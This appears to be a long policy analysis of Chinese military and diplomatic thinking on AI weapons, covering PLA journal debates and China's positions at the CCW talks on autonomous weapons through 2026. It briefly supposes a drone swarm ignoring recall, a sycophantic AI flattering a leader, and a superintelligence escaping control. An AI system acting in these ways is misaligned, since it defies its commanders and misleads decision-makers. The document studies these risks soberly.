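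Whether this counts as safety reasoning depends on what it would lead the army to do. Suppose a drone swarm keeps attacking after its commander has recalled it. A party official and a safety engineer would both find that intolerable, and both would want reliable communications, testing and a way to shut the swarm down. The official's motive is political, but the hazard is still loss of control in the ordinary sense. Armies everywhere want weapons they can control, and few want this only out of concern for humanity, so it would be arbitrary to exclude the official's concern from safety reasoning because of its motive.

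In other cases, party control and safety diverge. If a weapon carries out its orders exactly but mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, nobody has defied the party, so the wish for control gives no grounds for objection. Hong's argument about civilian deaths and the argument from responsibility both do. If a sycophantic system confirms a leader's belief that a war will be short, the chain of command is intact but the danger is enormous. And if an officer hesitates over an order that a machine would carry out at once, the machine may serve the party's interest better, even though the officer's hesitation could be the last safeguard.

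The party's motive therefore gives it a real reason to be cautious about systems that don't do what the leadership wants, but says little about how cautious it will be about other dangers. That caution also depends on the problem of control remaining unsolved. Metcalf expected that in the near term the PLA would use AI to improve its existing forces and would not field fully autonomous systems. But he thought it was undoubtedly developing autonomous weapons, and that it would be surprising if it did not add them to its arsenal once it was satisfied that it could control them.

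## What Chinese defence researchers argue in their journals

Chinese officers, weapons engineers and academics also write about military AI in specialist journals. Most readers of these journals work on the same problems, so the articles include technical detail that a newspaper for soldiers leaves out. Many of the articles are in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, where foreign researchers can search them by keyword.

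### What the studies sampled

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early attempt to read this literature systematically in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, which sorts the arguments in 58 articles by what they predict for military power and the stability of deterrence. CSET researcher Sam Bresnick followed it in 2024 with *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, on technical obstacles, and the shorter *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, on the danger that AI will turn a crisis into a larger war. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines how far Chinese authors measure their country against the United States. Su and Yuan's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), compiled for the European Leadership Network, is an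 annotated bibliography with long translated passages. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel writing in a journal of the American National Defense University, examined whether PLA authors overestimate AI, but he read theory articles in the PLA Daily and no academic journals.

| Study | Articles and dates | Selection | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58, from 2016 to 2020 | Work by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities | AI will improve targeting and strikes but weaken strategic stability |
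| Bresnick, on obstacles | 130, from 2020 to 2022, with close study of 59 | CNKI titles or abstracts that pair AI with deterrence, nuclear weapons, strategic stability or weapons | Little trust in present AI; weak data, standards and testing |
| Bresnick, on escalation | More than 50 | Academic articles on AI and future warfare | AI will make conflicts harder to contain |
| *The US Factor* | 140, from 1988 to 2022 | CNKI titles containing both "intelligent" and "military" | China must catch up with the United States; caution is rare |
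| Su and Yuan | Translated passages, up to 2023 | The compilers' choice | Authors split on whether AI is stabilising, but want people to make the final decision |
| Takagi | About 370, all from 2023; 132 mention intelligentization | Every military theory article in the PLA Daily that year | Authors know the dangers and still bet on AI |

Bresnick and the Lancaster study searched the same database for overlapping years, but Bresnick found deep misgivings about the technology, while the Lancaster study found authors overwhelmingly urging China to hurry. Their search terms explain much of the difference. Bresnick's terms, such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", tend to find articles about how wars start. The Lancaster study searched for titles containing "intelligent" and "military", which are more likely to belong to general surveys of what AI can do for an army, and it acknowledges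 that its sample leans towards believers in the technology.

After reading all 130 articles, Bresnick applied a second filter and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI, so the many worries in those 59 are to be expected. The other 71, more than half, apparently contained little about obstacles. He also treated recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. If an engineer advises the army to build better sensors, Bresnick takes this as doubt about the present ones. That is often a fair reading, but it means almost any suggested improvement can be counted as a worry.

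The studies here help show which dangers Chinese defence researchers write about in print and how they think those dangers would arise, but none can establish how common worry is among these researchers.

### How things could go wrong

Escalation, the growth of a crisis or small war into a bigger one, is the danger these authors raise most consistently. Almost every article in Bresnick's escalation study that discussed it argued that AI will make it harder to control. If each side lets its machines respond to the other's, they can act so fast that a clash goes through several rounds before any leader has decided anything. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and less controllable. Others warned that autonomous systems could push the combatants towards "infinite escalation".

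Opaque models add to the danger because a neural network may report an incoming missile without giving any reason that an officer could check in the few minutes available. One author translated by Su and Yuan argues that people are unlikely to believe a system that can't explain its instructions. Another author fears instead that officers will find it hard to stop a false alarm from an automated warning system. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, also reports the concern that neither side in a crisis could predict what the other's AI would do.

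The PLA has a particular problem with data because China has not fought a war for more than four decades. Its AI has to learn partly from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of combat, and may behave differently in a real war. According to Bresnick, researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Even a war might not provide good data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what happened. Bresnick's account of these complaints does not mention the false reporting by frightened officers, and the PLA Daily does not connect that reporting with AI.

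An enemy could exploit the same weaknesses. Small changes to an image can make a recognition system misread it, and false training data can make a system learn the wrong patterns from the start. One author in Su and Yuan's bibliography applies this to nuclear weapons, arguing that a country could disguise its mobile missile launchers to fool an opponent's AI, and that the opponent would struggle to verify the system's warnings.

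Testing should expose some of these faults, but authors in Bresnick's sample say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that China lacks adequate standards for testing AI weapons. Testing a drone on its own is also not enough if it has to work as part of a swarm. Some authors expect international competition to tempt armies to field systems before testing is finished. Rong and Hu later raised the same danger in the PLA Daily about AGI weapons.

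Specialists also raise the loss of accountability that Wu and Qiao described in the PLA Daily. One author in Su and Yuan's collection describes an autonomous weapon as a fusion of weapon and combatant, and asks who would be responsible if it broke the law of war, since the machine has neither a moral sense nor legal personality. Metcalf found the same question in a 2019 article by Cai and colleagues, AI specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They also warned that a self-improving superintelligence might control society or enslave humanity. This fear of losing control of AI appeared in a Chinese military journal several years before Rong and Hu's newspaper essay.

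AI that works well creates another danger. Nuclear deterrence depends on enough of each side's weapons surviving a first attack to strike back. Chinese authors fear that AI will become good enough at analysing satellite and sensor data to find mobile launchers, so that even conventional missiles could destroy a country's deterrent. One author points out that weakening a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate is dangerous even if an attacker could not destroy every launcher, because leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive come under pressure to use them first.

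Chinese authors connect this fear with specific American systems, including the AI-enabled AGM-158C anti-ship missile. CSET found that they tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compares this to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union. The fear may be sincere even if it is exaggerated, but because it is a fear of American AI, it gives China a reason to build more of its own.

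### Hurry or caution

Su and Yuan found Chinese experts split over whether AI would make nuclear deterrence more or less stable. One side argued that better information reduces the risk of a surprise attack and so gives leaders less reason to panic. The other argued that the country with the better AI would gain an advantage, and its rival would fear that its own weapons were vulnerable. Both effects could occur at once, and which was stronger would depend on how evenly the technology spread.

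The sharpest dissent in the Lancaster sample concerns the pace of adoption. In a 2022 article in *Military Digest*, Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticised colleagues who built military theories on a vague understanding of AI and a lot of imagination. They warned that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and so set back the PLA's modernisation. Their concern was military effectiveness, but it led them to recommend slower adoption, which few others in the sample did.

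Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, took the more usual position in 2017, writing that China "urgently needs to catch up" with the United States. The year before, Hu Xiaofeng had argued that an army can make up for old equipment by replacing it, but one that falls behind in AI may never recover, because war could come first. *The US Factor* reports that the most cited and most downloaded of its 140 articles was a paper Hu co-wrote on AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go.

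Yet Hu also warned in 2016 against being eager for quick success, and in 2025 he co-wrote the PLA Daily essay on the dangers of AGI. A researcher can take the risks seriously and still want China to move fast, so it would be a mistake to place him in either a safety camp or a race camp.

Some PLA Daily authors in Takagi's sample disagreed with sceptics such as Li and Du. They argued that critics focused too much on the weaknesses of current AI, and that ChatGPT had shown that larger models with more data can acquire unexpected abilities. One article compared the problems of conventional warfare with the horse manure that filled London's streets until cars replaced horses. The comparison shows that a new technology can make an old problem irrelevant, but not that armies will find the new technology easy to control.

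### A dispute over command

In 2019, Chinese military researchers disagreed in more specific terms over how much authority to give AI. They argued mainly in the PLA Daily, but they came from the institutions that also contribute to the journals. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) summarises their positions.

Li Minghai, of the National Security College at China's National Defense University, envisaged the most autonomy for AI. In January 2019 Li described three forms of AI decision-making. In the first, people contribute creativity and flexibility, and machines contribute speed and precision. In the second, a "cloud brain" connects scattered units, gathers their information and plays the central role in command. If a cyberattack damages the network, it can reorganise itself and keep making decisions. The third depends on further advances in neural networks.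 Li thought AI might then develop a deeper self-awareness and make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

Three months later Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science proposed a scheme with firmer limits. The title of their article says that it will "also discuss" autonomous decision-making, which suggests that they saw themselves as joining an existing argument, though not necessarily answering Li. They divided command into three levels:

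- **Tactical:** AI should have command authority in fast actions such as air, missile and network defence, where people react too slowly. People should keep direct command when an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.
- **Campaign:** Commanders can hand AI part of the work of planning operations, assigning duties, selecting targets and allocating resources.
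- **Strategic:** People must decide when to start and stop fighting, and must control weapons that could kill on a large scale. AI should only assist, however capable it becomes.

Wang Ronghui, of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, argued that people will remain the decisive factor in war because only they are capable of subjective action. Wang added that deep learning and advanced chips are themselves products of human wisdom. This doesn't settle who should approve a strike, because a machine that people designed can still choose the wrong target.

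The scheme from the Academy of Military Science is the most useful of the three because it specifies which decisions a machine may take. It is also more permissive than its insistence on human authority suggests. The authors classed choosing targets and authorising attacks as tactical decisions, and observed that armies were transferring this authority to AI at a growing pace. Hong would have objected, having argued in the 2021 PLA Daily column that humans had to keep the "right to fire".

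The scheme reserves the timing of a war for people, but a machine's tactical decision could start one, for example if an automated air-defence battery shot down a foreign aircraft during a crisis. The exception for politically sensitive cases is meant to prevent this, but it only works if somebody recognises in advance that the case is sensitive. The warnings about escalation at machine speed apply most strongly to the fast defensive action that Yuan Yun and colleagues wanted to automate.

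Four years later, Su and Yuan reported a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that people should keep the final decision. Iida summarises Yuan Yun's article in almost the same words, so the consensus may rest partly on that one text. Li's expectation of machine command also persisted. Takagi found PLA Daily authors who predicted in 2023 that AI would come to dominate battlefield decisions during a future phase. They cited language models' high scores in law, biology and English exams, which are weak evidence about a commander's job because a commander faces an enemy who hides information and fights back.

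### Reliability, safety and winning

An army that cared only about victory would share many of the worries in these journals, because it could lose battles if its missiles missed or an enemy hijacked its drones. Reliability is whether a system will do its job, while safety concerns the harm it might cause, even when it works perfectly. An air-defence system that mistakes an airliner for a bomber is both unreliable and unsafe. A system that dependably finds an enemy's nuclear launchers is reliable, but could still help to start a nuclear war.

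Bresnick gives twenty examples of Chinese concerns about the trustworthiness of AI. About six mention a danger, such as accidents, war between great powers or harm to society, or call for restrictions. The rest mostly say that AI is hard to explain, hard to predict or easy to fool, without saying who would suffer. This count is rough because the examples are short summaries, but it suggests that much of the published worry could be about either safety or performance.

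Most of the recommendations Bresnick collected call for better engineering, such as simulated data, algorithms that learn from small samples, and stronger networks. Some authors also propose giving drones more autonomy because jamming can cut the link to their operators, but this would reduce human control. Bresnick says that "at least one expert" explicitly advised caution in applying military AI, but that the authors generally appear to favour developing the new weapons.

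CSET found that Chinese experts also frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment. An earlier survey, *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020), described military authors whose argument mirrored the American one about a race with China. They believed that China was losing to the United States and Russia, and they cited American strategy documents as evidence of Washington's ambitions.

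An army may still hold back a weapon it worries is unreliable. But this restraint, like the party's caution about weapons it can't control, lasts only until engineers fix the fault, and it doesn't stop the army from using a dangerous weapon that works reliably.

The American military has the same mixture of motives. Bresnick finds that the Chinese doubts are largely in line with those of the US Department of Defense, and Takagi finds that PLA articles describe similar dangers to American ones. Neither made a systematic comparison, but their findings count against the idea that Chinese officers are unusually unaware of the faults of military AI.

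### How close the authors are to decisions

PLA affiliates wrote 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. The authors therefore work inside or close to the defence establishment, but they don't necessarily choose its weapons, and Bresnick makes no claim about their influence. He notes that even PLA researchers may not know about the newest systems, and that those who do are unlikely to write about them.

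Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a more senior figure who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, was more enthusiastic. He called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. One general doesn't speak for the high command, but his optimism is a reason not to assume that top leaders share the doubts in the journals.

Incentives probably affect which doubts appear in the journals. An engineer who describes an unsolved problem is also describing a project the PLA might fund. Researchers who complain about poor data are helping the PLA reach its goals, whereas those who argue that it should not build a weapon are questioning those goals. The journals are therefore likely to overrepresent faults that engineers can fix and underrepresent objections of principle.

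The PLA has funded some work on ethics, however. In one such study, described by Metcalf, Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology examined the "responsibility gap" that arises when autonomous weapons kill without a human making the decision. They concluded that the best weapon at present combines human judgement with automation. They cited only foreign sources, which fits the indirect style Metcalf finds in PLA writing.

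### Writing since 2025

The CNKI samples end in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so they record opinions about an earlier generation of AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. It finds strong interest in using AI to improve "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It also concludes that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that this could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Researchers had been publishing that warning for years, so if the conclusion is right, the concern may have spread from them to decision-makers.

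Yuan draws partly on Chinese articles from 2024 to 2026 and finds that trust in AI for nuclear command remains relatively low, with continued emphasis on human intervention. But Yuan also reports general confidence that nuclear deterrence will remain stable, because military uses of AI are still limited and nuclear powers protect their weapons by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. This view is calmer than the one in Bresnick's escalation study, but it is hard to tell whether opinion has changed, since Yuan cites no specific article for it and repeats much of the list of risks from the 2023 bibliography. At least some recent authors are more worried. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao examined in 2025 how American military AI affects strategic stability between the two countries, and Yuan cites them for the fear that it will upset the nuclear balance.

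In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examine official, military and academic texts. They find that the debate is active but prioritises party-led human control and favours ethical rules based on national sovereignty over universal ones. They also think Chinese actors are deliberately ambiguous so that they can cooperate abroad without giving up military options. If so, a vague call for human control may be a considered position that leaves room for weapons its writers do not want to rule out.

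The scholars in Bresnick's escalation study argue that AI will make escalation harder to control and nuclear conflict more likely. This contradicts official thinking. PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation can help achieve political aims, and Chinese crisis theory assumes that Beijing can control the process. In September 2024, Bresnick saw no indication that Beijing would soon change its approach to military crises.

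Later that year China and the United States jointly endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a position close to the one in the journals. No published evidence shows that the journals influenced this endorsement. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* notes that China has released little official information about its nuclear command system, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers' doubts have affected the system's design.

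## China's statements at the UN talks on autonomous weapons

China's diplomats defend the country's position on autonomous weapons to other governments mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. The treaty restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text for the members on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The members and the GGE both decide by consensus, so any single state can block a text.

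### What China has asked for since 2016

China's earliest proposal was its most ambitious. Kania (2018), an American specialist on the PLA, describes China's first two papers in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In the first, from December 2016, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. In the second, from April 2018, it did not repeat that support. It asked states to consider how existing law applied, and opposed any prejudged outcome that "may impede the development of AI technology".

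Within days, on 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation changed its position again and told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which lobbies for a treaty, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of these weapons. On the same day, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements are compatible, because a ban on use alone would still allow countries to build the weapons and their armies to keep them.

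In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a broader paper on military AI at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The South China Morning Post quoted him as calling for restraint in developing AI weapons, especially by great powers, and opposing the use of AI to seek "absolute military superiority". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted the following August, explains which weapons China would ban and which it would keep.

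By 2025 China had attached a condition to its support for binding rules. In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), made at the UN General Assembly that October, China backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of regulation.

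A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) did not call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or describe which ones to ban. In it, China asked the GGE to continue its discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible". The omission probably means little, because most of the paper is about landmine clearance and general principles. China wrote it for an annual meeting, and it reads like a speech for the general debate. The meeting skipped that debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group.

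Much of the rest of China's position has stayed the same for years. China wants the CCW to handle the subject, decisions to be made by consensus, and humanitarian concerns to be balanced with military needs. It repeated its call for restraint in the 2022 paper and at the General Assembly in 2025. Neither text mentions a Chinese weapon that the government has delayed, narrowed or given up.

### The five characteristics

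In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, repeating the list in its 2018 paper almost word for word.

In 2018, according to Kania, China used the five characteristics to describe LAWS as a whole, so a weapon without them fell outside the talks. In 2022 it used them to describe only the weapons to be banned, and accepted that other highly autonomous weapons also needed rules. China's position therefore covered more weapons, although the ban it proposed was as narrow as before.

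A loitering munition shows how the list works. It is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator might send one to attack any air-defence radar within a set area. The munition selects which radar to hit without the operator's approval, but the operator can call it back.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2022 paper | The munition |
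|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal charge and the means to deliver it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control at any point in the task | Doubtful: nobody approves the target, but somebody can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | No, if it can tell radars from other objects |
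| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, if its software is fixed |

Only the first characteristic clearly applies to the munition, so China would class it as acceptable if it also complies with the laws of war. Yet the munition picks its own targets, the feature that worries most supporters of a treaty.

The case is harder if the enemy jams the radio link, because the munition continues and the operator can no longer recall it. It is then lethal, autonomous and, in practice, impossible to terminate, but it still attacks only radars and learns nothing new. Armies are likely to face this case, since some Chinese defence researchers have recommended more autonomy for drones because jamming can cut the link.

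### Whether a weapon must have all five

Critics usually read the list as cumulative, meaning that a weapon is banned only if it has every characteristic. Gerald Mako, a researcher at a Cambridge University forum on Central Asia, takes this view in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, and on his reading the jammed munition is legal.

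The wording is less clear than that. China wrote that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon should "include but not limited to" the five, which shows that the list is incomplete but not how many of the characteristics a weapon must have to be unacceptable. Adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower if every characteristic is required, but broader if each is a warning sign.

The next paragraph of the paper supports Mako. It describes weapons with "all of the five characteristics" as clearly anti-human, and suggests that states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems". This is the only ban that China proposed. But while the sentence treats having all five characteristics as enough for a ban, it does not state that a weapon with only four would be acceptable.

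China's description of acceptable weapons also counts against the cumulative reading. These weapons must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them "at any time", and they must comply with basic principles of international humanitarian law, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm. The jammed munition fails the second requirement. Since the paper offers only two categories, a weapon that doesn't qualify as acceptable should count as unacceptable, even if it has only three of the five characteristics.

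Mako is therefore right about the ban China spelled out, but goes too far when he writes that Beijing insists on all five. The paper leaves a group of weapons that fit neither description. This gap matters because the paper would have an international instrument prohibit unacceptable weapons but let each country choose its own measures for acceptable ones. A government that wanted the jammed munition could argue that it was acceptable, and the paper has no provision that would settle the question.

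Under a narrow reading, China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already break international humanitarian law, and few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. The proposal therefore does not show that China worries about autonomous weapons, because a government that only wanted to look responsible would also make it.

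The fifth characteristic, that a weapon can teach itself abilities beyond human expectations, is more revealing because China could have written a narrow definition without it. Such weapons were far from being used in April 2018. China's diplomats were describing loss of control about a year before AI specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science raised the fear in a journal. But the diplomats made it a condition that a weapon must meet to be banned, which helps exclude nearly every existing weapon.

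### What "human control" permits

Chinese delegates regularly say that autonomous weapons must stay under human control, but China's 2022 paper does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows an acceptable weapon to have "a high degree of autonomy", and explains human control in terms of whether people can use the weapon reliably, manage it and suspend it. A person who watches the munition and could stop it meets this description without choosing a target.

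Mako concludes in his Lieber Institute article that the Chinese position is closer to supervision by a human "on the loop" than to human approval of every strike. That is a fair reading, and it matches what PLA Daily writers accept. The position falls short of the "right to fire" that one contributor to the newspaper in 2021 wanted to reserve for people. It is also hard to reconcile with the Defence Ministry's complaint in March 2026 about algorithms that decide who lives and dies, because under the 2022 paper an algorithm may make that decision as long as a person has the chance to overrule it.

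An operator needs time and attention to make good use of the chance to suspend an attack. Suppose one operator supervises twelve munitions, and each begins its dive eight seconds after selecting a target. If four select targets at the same moment, the operator has two seconds to check each one. The operator could still suspend the attack "at any time", but might not have time to work out whether to do so. These numbers are invented, but any system in which one person watches many fast weapons has this problem.

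The 2022 paper does include other safeguards. China asks for comprehensive training of the people who develop and use these weapons. It also asks for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout the weapons' life cycle, but doesn't specify which interaction is necessary.

Other governments have also resisted a stricter standard. In September 2026, the Turkish delegation told the GGE that references to control should not require constant, direct control over a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of control. China's flexible idea of supervision is common among countries that are building such weapons, so it is poor evidence that China is unusually careless.

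### Two critics and the case for caution

Kania argued in 2018 that China was being deliberately ambiguous to keep its options open. In this view, supporting a ban on weapons that hardly anyone wanted let China side with the campaigners while implicitly legitimising the weapons it planned to build. Kania contrasted the diplomats' definition with one from the PLA's dictionary of military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The loitering munition easily fits the PLA's definition.

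The diplomats' definition was narrower than the dictionary's, but the two don't contradict each other, because the dictionary defines AI weapons in general and the diplomats were describing only those that states should worry about. The dictionary also dates from 2011, and Kania acknowledged that military thinking had changed since then.

Kania's second argument is that China might be trying to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence over such weapons. This would be an example of what the PLA calls "legal warfare", in which an army uses law to restrict its enemy and justify itself. The suggestion is plausible and fits the calls for restraint by "great powers". But a government that uses a rule against its rival can also want the rule for its own sake. Kania thought the PLA unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield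 in any case, because its commanders dislike giving up control even to other people.

Mako worries most about who answers for mistakes. International humanitarian law holds commanders responsible for unlawful attacks, but responsibility becomes hard to trace when a machine chose the target and a person was only "appropriately" involved. He also objects that China reveals very little about how it checks the legality of new weapons, though he finds that other major powers reveal about as little.

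China's wish to settle definitions first is reasonable. In the 2022 paper, China pointed out that the technology has civilian as well as military uses, and that autonomy in one part of a weapon need not cause indiscriminate harm. A reconnaissance drone may fly itself for hours and never fire. Warships have long carried guns that can track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time. A treaty that banned "autonomous weapons" without defining them might be read to cover both or neither. Governments that read it strictly would give up weapons that others kept under another name. China therefore asked the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

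The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that GGE delegates spent the morning of 31 August 2026 on a single paragraph describing the weapons under discussion. The United States wanted the text to mention lethal force, as China had in 2022. France opposed defining lethality because humanitarian law does not define it. South Africa wanted to cover only systems that can "positively" identify a target. Each choice would have changed which weapons were covered.

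Supporters of a treaty reply that states can settle definitions while they negotiate. The African states argued this at the same session, and Brazil, speaking for a group of 39 CCW members that included several African states but not China, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Delay also makes a ban harder to agree on. States agreed to ban blinding lasers, which China cites as a model, in 1995, before any army had used them. Armies already use weapons with autonomous functions, and they have more to lose from a ban with each year of discussion. China's condition is that states first agree on definitions, but the CCW works by consensus, so China can itself block that agreement.

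### The September 2026 report

In early September 2026 the GGE met part of that condition. After three years of work, it agreed on a set of "elements" for a future instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises them. The GGE described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without its operator intervening, and can cause death. The description excludes a system when people decide the specific target and time of an attack.

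This description covers the loitering munition. In a United Nations transcript, the chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the description is based on capability: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." It covers a weapon if the commander names only a class of targets, such as radars, and the machine chooses among them, but not if the commander picks out a particular formation of vehicles. This is true whether or not the weapon can be recalled. China's position had changed a great deal since 2018, when it described LAWS as weapons that nobody could stop.

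Under the elements, states should also keep LAWS under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and, where feasible, make sure the weapon can be switched off. They should guard against bias in data and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Responsibility cannot pass from people to a machine.

Agreement required large concessions. Two days before the end, the chairman removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which suggests a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing law. Austria regretted losing the paragraph's provisions, including those on manufacturing, according to the United Nations transcript of that sitting. Austria later complained, without naming countries, that "a few delegations" had made far-reaching changes at the last minute. Løvold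 (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names the United States and Russia. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the GGE had restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

China welcomed the result. At a preparatory meeting on 7 September, its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The next day, the delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" under the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", according to another United Nations transcript. Speech-recognition software produced both transcripts, partly from interpreters' words, so the exact phrasing is uncertain.

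Russia was much more negative at the same sitting. Its delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and stressed the advantages of autonomous weapons. China supported further rules but did not say that they should be binding. It asked for whatever mandate everyone could accept, which under the consensus rule meant one that Russia and the United States could accept. It could instead have said that the new description met its first condition, and asked for negotiations on the remaining one, the scope of regulation.

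### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on autonomous weapons on 6 November 2025. The Lieber Institute article reports that 156 states supported a text urging the GGE to complete its elements before the next Review Conference. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

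On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, 163 states voted in favour, five voted against (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus) and nine abstained, again including China.

China's two abstentions are consistent with its statement that the time for negotiations had not yet come, and they kept it from being counted among the opponents. But they are little evidence of how strongly China feels, because they did not affect the result. A government that wants a treaty later could have abstained, and so could one that never wants a treaty, as long as other states were willing to take the blame for opposing it.

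The second abstention is more informative than the first. Between the votes, the GGE had agreed on a working description, one of the two things China had asked for, but China abstained again. This was still consistent with its other condition, agreement on what to prohibit, which states had not reached. If China abstains again after they reach it, it will be harder to accept that these conditions explain its votes.

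### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. It had to decide what the GGE would do next. 日本時事新聞 sets out the main proposals:

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 |
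| Proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 |

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia said existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections.

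Løvold describes how the text was weakened over the week. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its operative words were all in brackets. On Friday, supporters of a treaty first called it a "framework protocol", then proposed an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, they had reduced their proposal to a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

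The GGE will work on the instrument for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the previous mandate, which only allowed the group to collect elements for the instrument.

China's role in these events is unclear. JURIST, Løvold and 日本時事新聞 all identify the United States or Russia as resisting a stronger mandate, but none describes what China said or did that week. The final document doesn't name the objectors, and delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors. The conference adopted the mandate by consensus, so China did not block it, and the outcome fits China's September request for a mandate acceptable to all.

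China's silence while Russia was refusing the word "negotiate" does not show that China supported the majority, since a state that quietly opposed binding rules would also have had no reason to speak up. There is also no evidence that China worked behind the scenes to weaken the text. Its preference would be clear only if Russia and the United States dropped their objections and left China to accept a binding protocol or block it alone.

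### What the papers reveal about debate in China

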